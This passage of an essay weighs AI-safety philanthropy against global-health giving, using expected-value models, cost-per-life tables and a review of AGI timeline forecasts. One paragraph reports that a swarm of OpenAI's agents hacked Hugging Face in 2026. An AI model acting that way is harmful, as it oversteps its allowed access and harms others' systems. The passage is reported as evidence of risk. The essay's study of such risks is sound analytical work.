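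p × ∫ (v_E + v_S × n(st)) e^(−rt) dt

where v_E is the value of life on Earth, v_S is the value of one settled star, which Tarsney sets at 5% of v_E, and n(st) is the number of stars people have reached after t years at speed s. The last factor, e^(−rt), is the chance that nothing has cancelled the grant's effect by then. A later extinction would cancel it.

According to Thorstad, the second option wins if the risk, r, is below 1.34% a century. At that rate, the effect has an even chance of lasting about 5,100 years. Thorstad thinks settlers would fill each new world before moving on. If they take a thousand years to do that and the next star is five light-years away, they spread at 0.5% of the speed of light. Then r has to be below 0.145% a century, a rate at which the effect has an even chance of lasting about 48,000 years.

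Both limits are far below 20%, so this model needs a time of perils too. But a donor who doesn't know the true rate should average the values that the possible rates give, rather than put her average rate into the formula. In the simple model, if the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, the average risk is about 10%, which makes survival worth ten centuries. Averaging the value of survival at each rate gives about 500 centuries, nearly all of it from the safer case. Unpredictability therefore reduces a grant's expected value less than it seems to, as long as the donor gives real weight to the possibility that some effects last.

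If no project today clearly improves the far future, society could still pay for research into which ones would, or save the money. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes their case much harder to defeat, because a critic has to show that nobody will ever find a good project. This argument gives weaker support for making a large AI grant this year.

### Small chances of enormous payoffs

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case may require taking very small probabilities at face value. Critics call this fanaticism, because it lets a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit outweigh any ordinary good. Some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold.

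Such a rule gives odd results when applied to a donor's own chance of making a difference. Greaves and MacAskill guess that a $1 billion grant has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks of death. At that rate, a $100 gift has a one-in-a-trillion chance. If ten million such donors all followed the rule and ignored their own chances, none of them would give, although together they could provide the full $1 billion.

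Ignoring very small probabilities is more plausible when the rule is applied to the chance that the future is enormous. A donor who ignores anything less likely than one in a million would disregard the one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and use Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^14 lives instead. She could still fund AI safety, but Thorstad's objections would matter a great deal to her.

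The best argument for following expected value anyway is that each step towards fanaticism looks reasonable. Suppose a donor would always accept a 1% smaller chance of success, in relative terms, if success became 1,000 times as valuable. After 2,000 such trades, she has exchanged a certain benefit for about a two-in-a-billion chance of a vastly larger one. To avoid this, she has to refuse a trade that looks just like the others. Someone who always follows expected value has to give up saving a million people for certain in exchange for a tiny chance of a good future, however tiny the chance, if that future is valuable enough.

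Enormous estimates of the future population are also little help in choosing what to fund. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 0.01% chance to a future of 10^52 people, so lowering extinction risk by one in 10^20 saves 10^28 lives in expectation. But if bed nets lower that risk by even one in 10^30, perhaps because healthier countries are more stable, they save 10^18 expected lives in the far future, far more than they save from malaria. Whether the future holds 10^14 people or 10^52, the AI grant comes out ahead only if it lowers the risk by more than nets do for the same money. Greaves and MacAskill think it unlikely that nets would also be best for the far future. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what each project does.

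Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that preventing extinction clearly has infinite expected value, since there is some chance of creating infinite value. If so, a bed net also has infinite expected value, provided it has any chance of helping humanity survive, and donors can no longer use expected value to choose between bed nets and extinction prevention.

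## 2021 to 2026: what a dollar must achieve, counting only people alive now

A donor can avoid the astronomical numbers by leaving future generations out of the calculation. About eight billion people are alive now, so a grant that lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation. This argument doesn't depend on longtermism or a decisive century, but it does depend on AGI arriving fairly soon. By 2085, everyone alive today will be dead or at least 58, so a catastrophe then would take far fewer years of life from them.

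### What the US government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which first appeared in 2023 and has since been revised, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. Thornley is a philosopher who was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and the paper's 2024 version lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

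Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next century, it uses Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, so the chance of catastrophe is 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9. After allowing for deaths from other causes, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

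Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that spreading the risk evenly may overstate the danger this decade. Ord's figure for AI also includes catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control to machines, that would not meet the definition because they leave most people alive.

They estimate that a decade of precautions would cost $320 billion, and round this up to $400 billion. Most of the money would go to pandemics, including $122 billion for a network to detect new pathogens in American waterways and sewage. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. They expect the package to lower the chance of a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support this with a thought experiment in which we imagine a very large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of those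 worlds.

They value the lives saved as US government agencies do, by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used in 2021, and its main figure was $11.8 million.

A reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the full benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit falls to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8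 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The pandemic measures have firmer support than the rest because pandemics, unlike AI catastrophes, have a historical record. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

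Governments may underspend on preventing extinction partly because the risk itself makes people discount the future more. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), this weakens their incentive to invest in prevention. For example, adding a 2% yearly risk of extinction to a 2% discount rate cuts the present value of a benefit due in 30 years from 55% to 31% of its full value. This makes slow projects less attractive, but a measure that removes a fixed share of this year's risk is worth more when the risk is high.

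### Why longtermism gets a limited role

Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument would justify too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should impose huge sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security, much medical care and all arts funding, and pay researchers large salaries to avoid any technology that could be dangerous, but voters would soon remove such a government.

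They also argue that the sacrifices would add little safety, because the best precautions already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each precaution leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

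They think longtermists should persuade citizens to pay for projects that do little for people now, such as refuges whose occupants could rebuild civilisation. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Some evidence suggests that people can be persuaded. In one survey, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

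One objection is that cost-benefit tests may persuade civil servants but bore voters and politicians, who might care more about the end of humanity. Shulman and Thornley can accept this because their test only limits what governments should fund, so campaigners can still use other arguments.

### The bar for a donor

A project can be good value for the US government but a poor use of a donor's money, because the government compares it with other ways to save American lives at about $7 million each, whereas a donor can save a life abroad for about $5,000. Counting people in every country, the $400 billion package saves five million lives in expectation if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which works out to $80,000 per life. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life.

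The package's $10 billion for AI safety might do better. To match bed nets, it would have to save two million lives, which means lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. That is 8% of the package's benefit on Shulman and Thornley's best guess, or 40% on their minimum, for about 3% of the money. They don't estimate the benefit of AI safety separately. They wrote that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. At its 2026 pace, Coefficient Giving alone would spend $10 billion in a decade, so the cheapest opportunities may already be funded.

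A donor could instead pay people to lobby for the package. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of getting it adopted. Even if the package saves only the minimum estimate of 5 million lives, the campaign saves 50,000 in expectation, costing the donor $200 each. If the government spent the $400 billion elsewhere at $7 million per life, it would save only about 57,000 people. The 1% is invented, and the result also depends on the package working, but lobbying is the most direct way for a donor to use Shulman and Thornley's argument.

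The calculation is simpler for a grant that pays for safety work directly. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on global health saves 200,000 people. Extinction would kill eight billion, so to save as many people in expectation, the same sum spent on safety must reduce extinction risk by 1 in 40,000.

| Cost of saving a life | Lives saved by $1 billion | Required reduction in the chance of extinction |
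|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 333,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| $8,000 | 125,000 | 1 in 64,000 |
| $15,000 | 67,000 | 1 in 120,000 |

The first row matches an estimate in GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023, since updated) for preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria. The average child gets 4.4 monthly treatments at $1.37 each, so $3,000 protects about 500 children for a season. GiveWell estimates that the medicine prevents 46% of malaria deaths during the months when 70% of them occur. The forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* gives GiveWell's 2025 range for its top charities as $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved. In late 2026, Scott Alexander's *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About “The Altruists”* still gave about $5,000.

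The price of saving a life will probably rise. In 2021 Elie Hassenfeld, who co-founded GiveWell with Karnofsky, expected it to go from $5,000 to $6,000 or $8,000 and called this "a great thing", because it would mean the cheaper opportunities were gone. Coefficient Giving also expects the price to rise once other funders arrive. It has lowered its funding bar to what it considers about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell was using 8 times in late 2025. If saving a life costs $5,000 at a bar of 8, it costs about $8,900 at 4.5, and reaches $15,000 only when the bar falls to about 2.7. Lowering the bar that far may take a lot of money, since a contributor to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* thinks new donors could spend tens of billions of dollars on proven, cost-effective programmes. Cuts in government aid also slow the rise by leaving more good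 programmes without funding.

Counting years of life instead of lives gives nearly the same bar. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that the average American would lose about 44 years of life to extinction. If that holds worldwide, the total loss would be about 350 billion years. Coefficient Giving now funds health programmes that save a healthy year for $100, so $1 billion saves ten million healthy years. To match that, the AI grant has to lower extinction risk by about 1 in 35,000.

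A 10% chance that AI kills everyone in five years would only slightly reduce the value of bed nets, so it would hardly change how much good a dollar must do elsewhere to match them. Nets that normally add 40 years of life would still add 36.5 years on average. Some people argue that nets are worth much less if AI may soon kill everyone, because a child saved today might live only five more years. The reduction would be that large if extinction in five years were certain, since the nets would then add only five years.

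How hard it is to reach 1 in 40,000 depends on how dangerous AI is. The billion dollars has to remove 1/4,000 of the risk if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, or 1/400 if the chance is 1%.

### The price of a small reduction in risk

People often compare these grants by what it costs to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people at stake, that reduction saves 800,000 lives in expectation. A donor should therefore pay up to $4 billion for it if bed nets save a life for $5,000, and up to $12 billion if they save one for $15,000.

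One well-known figure comes from Open Philanthropy's attempt to value its "last dollar", the least useful dollar it expects to spend. A new grant should do at least as much good as that dollar, because otherwise the funder could keep the money and do better later. Ajeya Cotra described the estimate in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She divided the cost of a project that might run to billions of dollars by the small fraction of existential risk it might remove. The result was about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points.

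That is $25,000 per living person saved, five times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. But the estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which Open Philanthropy chose because it seemed robust and could absorb a lot of money. Open Philanthropy treated the result as a cautious lower bound on how much good its last dollar could do. At the time, Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

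In 2021, someone on an effective altruism forum asked how many dollars people would trade for a 0.01-point reduction in existential risk over the next century. An answer shows what a person would pay for the reduction, but is little evidence of what a grant can achieve. One participant was more interested in how people had reached their numbers than in the numbers themselves.

Analysts who have tried to estimate the effect directly often assume logarithmic returns. One estimated that AI safety costs less per living person saved than GiveWell's charities, but only for roughly the first $3 billion. Coefficient Giving would spend that within three years at more than $1 billion a year.

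The table converts the estimates to the same units. It counts eight billion lives, except for Shulman and Thornley's package, where it counts the five billion deaths in their definition of a catastrophe.

| Estimate | Cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 points | Cost per living person saved |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, whole package, minimum effect | $40 billion | $80,000 |
| Cotra, faster response to pathogens | $20 billion | $25,000 |
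| Shulman and Thornley, whole package, best guess | $8 billion | $16,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | $10 billion | $12,500 |
| Cook and Corlouer, AI safety, average from $4 billion to $40 billion | about $10 million | about $13 |
| A forum commenter, work to slow down AI | $1 million | $1.25 |

Cook and Corlouer's estimate comes from a model whose inputs are mostly guesses, and the other estimates are judgements about how much a programme might help. None is based on a measured fall in existential risk. The highest cost per life is 64,000 times the lowest.

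Greaves and MacAskill's guess made AI safety thousands of times better than bed nets when future people counted, but nets do better when only people alive now count. By their guess, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save an expected 80,000 living people, while the same amount spent on nets at $5,000 per life would save 200,000. If nets cost $15,000 per life, AI safety does slightly better. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% instead of their 0.1%, and the money still removes 1% of the risk, it saves eight million people at $125 each. This is a strong case for someone who believes both figures, but it assumes that $1 billion can still remove 1% of a risk that is 100 times larger.

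### What donors can observe

Health charities can test their work in some villages and compare those villages with others. On GiveWell's advice, Coefficient Giving funded a grant that provides an antibiotic to infants in Burkina Faso. In a large randomised trial, mass treatment with this drug cut child deaths by about 14%.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that nobody can run such a trial for existential risk, because we can't create several worlds and try a different strategy in each. It suggests looking at intermediate results instead, and reducing a project's claimed effect when success depends on many people or steps. Suppose a dangerous flaw gets fixed only if a researcher finds it, a funder pays for the search and a company acts on the result. If all three claim the whole benefit, they count it three times. The Shapley value, a standard way to share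 credit among people who depend on one another, would give each a third.

Some intermediate results are now available. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research was one of two main groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had helped start Redwood and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that its early bets on AI "have aged really well", and that such infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

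At $5,000 per life, $36 million would save 7,200 people. To match that, the grant has to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.1 million. The Hugging Face analysis doesn't show that it does, though it is easy to believe that a competent group of investigators lowers the risk by that much. The breach is evidence that the danger is real and that somebody needed the relevant skills. To show that the grant reduced the danger, Redwood's supporters would have to identify something OpenAI or another company did differently because of Redwood's work, and then estimate how much that mattered.

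### Grants that may do harm

Safety work can also speed up AI development. Researchers developed training with human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, and the sales attracted more investment.

Funding can also strengthen a single AI company. Besides the $30 million for OpenAI, Moskovitz put his own money into Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million by late 2025. Earlier that year, he and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large profit would go to charity and to avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest. The transfer changed who benefits from the shares, but the original investment may still have sped up the race between AI companies.

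If a grant might raise extinction risk instead of lowering it, its potential benefit must be larger to justify the same spending. Suppose a grant lowers the risk by x with probability q, and otherwise raises it by x. Its expected reduction is x(2q − 1). With a 60% chance of helping, the expected reduction is a fifth of x, so x must be 1 in 8,000 for a billion-dollar grant to match bed nets at $5,000 per life. With a 90% chance of helping, 1 in 32,000 is enough.

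Even a successful effort to slow down AI could be bad for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley accept that very cautious regulation might deprive the present generation of cures and other life-extending technologies. About 60 million people die each year. If safe advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths, and it would have to lower extinction risk by about 1 in 1,300 to make up for them. A longtermist who follows Bostrom can treat that loss as tiny. Two donors who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree about whether to fund a campaign for a pause.

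In 2016, Hilary Greaves raised a more general problem, which philosophers call cluelessness. Like Tarsney's challenge, it starts from long-run effects that nobody can foresee. If you hold a door open for a stranger, you may change whom he meets and which children are born. Greaves thinks we can ignore such effects when we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. Cases are harder when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A safety grant might train the researcher who prevents a disaster, or one who later helps a careless company catch up. If the donor can't say whether the chance of helping is 40% or 60%, she can't use the formula to determine whether the grant is better than doing nothing.

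Cluelessness about the distant future is a problem for bed nets as well, because saving a child changes population, politics and economic growth for centuries. A donor who counts only people alive now can leave out most of those effects. She then compares a benefit from nets that researchers have measured with an AI grant that may help or harm the same people within a few decades. Cluelessness is therefore less of a problem for her than for a longtermist, but this doesn't strengthen the case for the AI grant over nets.

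### Does robust work solve the problem?

The usual reply is to fund projects that help in almost any scenario, which Karnofsky called "robustly good actions". Likely candidates include training experts, investigating accidents, measuring what new systems can do and protecting models from theft. Berger similarly argues for funding expertise before governments are ready to regulate, since regulators might later hire those experts.

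Each of these can still go wrong. An investigation helps if a company fixes the problems it finds, but a reassuring report might lead the company to release a dangerous system sooner. Governments can use measurements to spot danger, but companies can also compete over the scores. Some of the experts will go to work on making AI more powerful. Protecting models from theft seems safer, because fewer criminals and hostile governments would get them, though it also protects the lead of whichever company gets the help.

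Some of Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures are among the most robust, because better masks and early detection help whether a pathogen comes from nature, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI assistant. But they would do little against an AI that attacked without using a pathogen, so a donor who chooses them for their reliability addresses only part of the risk.

Robust work can justify its funding with a smaller effect. Raising the chance that a grant helps from 60% to 90% cuts the effect it needs to a quarter of what it was. But the size of the effect still matters. If $1 billion of careful testing were certain to lower extinction risk by 1 in 200,000, it would save 40,000 living people in expectation and harm nobody, but spending the same money on bed nets would save five times as many.

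## 2022 to 2026: how the forecasts moved and what they can bear

For a donor who counts only people alive now, the case for this funding depends on AGI arriving while most of them are still living. Between 2022 and 2026, many forecasters came to think it would, and some now expect it around 2030.

People have long tried to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar comparisons around 2000 and both predicted the late 2020s, more than ten years earlier than Moravec's revised date.

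In 2022, two years after her biological anchors report, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability for 2030 from about 8% to 15%. AI had done better on some tests than forecasters expected, but she had also adopted a less demanding threshold. In 2020 it was a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judged that most of her disputed assumptions had held up well, although he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible.

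### Different events, different dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, in April 2025. The group also forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People might still choose every research direction at that point. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their median dates for this milestone about a year and a half earlier.

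Cotra now forecasts when AI will reach "parity", first in AI research and later in AI production. AI reaches parity in research when a company would be better off losing its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. Parity in production also covers chips, power plants and everything else that AI needs, so it requires robots that can mine and build. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her dates beside Ryan Greenblatt's, but his definition of parity in production includes the ability to win wars.

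The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Metaculus asks its users when a single system will be able to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on exams and programming problems.

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier median | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 (in 2020) | 2040 (in 2022) |
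| Cotra | Parity in AI research | – | early 2030 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | – | mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | – | early 2031 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and war | – | late 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 (in 2025) | mid-2028 (in April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated coder | early 2032 (in 2025) | mid-2030 (in April 2026) |
| Metaculus | General AI system | 2039 (in 2022) | 2032 (in July 2026) |
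| AI Impacts survey | Machines better at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |

Two people who forecast 2030 and 2034 may therefore agree completely. The wording of a question can matter even more. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a self-published review, points out that researchers' median forecast is roughly 70 years later when a survey asks about automating all occupations instead of all tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions describe nearly the same event. A donor shouldn't put much weight on the exact year in either answer.

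Some of the disagreement is real. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thought AI that could sustain itself without people was more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, put his median at 50 years and saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

The forecasters with early dates are not independent of one another. Kokotajlo partly relies on the judgement of Lifland and Greenblatt, and Cotra has said she defers heavily to Greenblatt and people with similar experience. Four similar medians from this group are therefore much weaker evidence than four from independent forecasters.

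The AI Futures Project also assumes that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. If a donor thinks that governments or the companies themselves may slow development, her median should be later. For example, a one-in-three chance of a five-year delay adds more than a year and a half to the average arrival date.

### METR's time horizon

Much of the recent movement in forecasts comes from one series of measurements. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, collects tasks in programming and machine learning, and times or estimates how long each takes a human professional. It then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a five-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a professional five hours, however long the model itself takes.

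The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months, and within 2025 alone about every three and a half. Starting from five hours, the horizon would reach about 16 hours after a year at the slowest of these rates and about 54 hours at the fastest.

Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes how quickly her forecast went out of date. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by December. In February METR published a measurement for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which it later corrected to about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, then expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

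METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few hard tasks left. When it tested Opus 4.6, it had 19 tasks that would take people longer than eight hours. Only five of those times came from people doing the task, and METR had estimated the rest. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks at least once in several attempts. If a model can do most of the hardest tasks, METR can't tell at what task length it would start to fail half the time. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 15 months of progress at a doubling every four months.

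Long tasks also make the measure harder to interpret. One person might need a year for a big software project that ten people could divide into pieces of a few weeks each. Cotra suspects an AI able to do 80-hour tasks reliably might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. She doesn't expect this to work fully, because just dividing up a six-month project well may take months and a good understanding of the whole project.

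Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gave several reasons for caution about the shorter tasks too. METR's tasks are fairly well specified and come from the field where AI is probably strongest. METR times people who are new to the software they work on, and an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. When a model has a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, METR's rule of thumb is that it always succeeds on about a third of them, sometimes succeeds on another third and always fails on the rest, so trying twice wouldn't let it do every task.

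Greenblatt's estimates of the 50% horizon vary widely with the choice of tasks. On large programming jobs that need few new ideas and that a computer can easily check, he thinks the horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On a random selection of work inside AI companies, he thinks it is only a third to half as long as on METR's tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of 240 hours on the first kind of work and four to six hours on the second.

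AI does much worse at work that nobody can easily check. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put one system in charge of a café in Stockholm. The system hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin regrets that nobody can yet tell whether AI is improving faster at work that is easy to check or at work that is hard to check. If the gap is widening, the trend in AI's programming ability could continue for years without producing a system that could run a company.

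### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI could bring these dates forward by doing AI research. Anthropic has reported that its AI, Claude, writes 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. But Wiblin notes that programming is only one part of the research, and takes up less of people's time as AI does more of it.

Anthropic also looked at cases in which its researchers had gone in the wrong direction, and found that its Mythos model would have suggested something better in 64% of them. People had picked these cases because a human had made a mistake, so the figure doesn't show that the model is close to replacing researchers. In cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the model's suggestion was better only 20% of the time. AI judged the suggestions in both sets of cases.

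Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers range from almost nothing to fourfold. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited an Anthropic staff survey from that April with an average of 4x, up from 1.25x in a survey seven months earlier. The two surveys are not quite comparable because the earlier figure came from 30 of the heaviest users. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Greenblatt estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

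The AI Futures Project has a simple model that turns such estimates into a date. If AI makes programmers u times as fast today, the extra speed u − 1 doubles every d months, and an automated coder requires a speed-up of U, then

months until an automated coder = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's best guesses are that the present speed-up is 2x, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that the required speed-up is 20x. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving May 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, the same formula gives the spring of 2030. If Anthropic's staff are right that it is 4x, and the extra speed doubles every three and a half months, the formula gives the spring of 2027. People who accept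 the same model can therefore disagree by three years, mostly because they disagree about the present speed-up.

The project made two other estimates, one from METR's horizons and one from AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. I think this agreement deserves only a little weight, because the same few people guessed the inputs for every method. The group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its members also adjust the results by hand. For example, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out.

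Faster programming may not lead to much faster AI progress. Wiblin reports that Mythos, a much larger model than its predecessors, represented six months of normal progress in three months on Anthropic's own index of AI capabilities. Over the next two months, progress returned to its usual rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. This is only one more data point, but it suggests that the jump came from building a bigger model rather than from AI improving itself.

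Companies also need chips to run experiments, which even an unlimited supply of AI researchers wouldn't provide. Problems also get harder. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took him a year as a student ten years ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared software. By that measure some researchers have become hundreds of times more productive, yet the field has advanced at a roughly constant rate.

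Greenblatt has tested both sides of this by giving AI systems large projects. On two big programming jobs, they did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a difficult piece of AI research, they did a few days' to a little over a week's worth, because they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue. He still raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That is a Bayes factor of a little over two, smaller than the factor from MacAskill's single good trial.

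Even these forecasters think some of the companies' predicted dates are too early. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* is named after a year that not all of its authors considered the most likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030.

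The forecasts that accompanied the story were also very uncertain. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's version of one model gave a median of 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. An update a month later moved the median to 2029 and the interval to 2026–2052. A second model's estimate moved from 2028 to 2030, and its new interval extended to 2095. Three professional forecasters the team consulted gave a combined median of 2032.

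One model's extension of METR's trend had a serious weakness. It allowed for each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings fit within 40 months, so the projected horizon reaches any required length by then. The starting horizon also makes little difference. To reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, a system that starts at one hour needs about 22 months, and one that starts at one minute needs about 30. With a constant doubling time of four months, the gap between them would be about two years instead of eight months.

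Some acceleration is plausible, because an AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes may be able to keep working indefinitely. Greenblatt thinks this has already begun for programming tasks that are easy to check. But the date then depends heavily on a guess about the curve. The AI Futures Project now calls this a huge weakness of forecasts based on time horizons. It adds that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

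The authors have also compared the story with events. In April 2026 they thought AI was advancing at about 65% of the story's pace, and by August they had raised that estimate to 70–90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They were right that coding would be the big development of early 2026. They imagined Chinese AI companies about six months behind the leading American one, and a separate comparison puts the gap at about seven months. They wrongly expected the Chinese government to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and American companies to be secure against sophisticated criminals by then. Their largest numerical error was to expect the public to pay more attention to AI than one survey suggests it does.

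Few AI forecasters publish predictions this easy to check, and the results are good enough to take the group's short-term forecasts seriously. But the group chose the measures, graded itself, and dropped some older predictions from the August comparison. The events that matter most to a donor come later in the story, when AI rapidly improves itself and then either takes over or doesn't, and being right about coding in 2026 does little to confirm that part of the forecast.

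### What interest rates can tell us

Forecasters in this small group may share the same blind spots, so it would help to have evidence from people with money at stake. The prize-winning essay by Halperin, Chow and Mazlish looked for it in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, and used a standard equation:

r = ρ + σg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and m is the yearly chance of human extinction. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2%, σ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, the rate would be 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate by ten percentage points.

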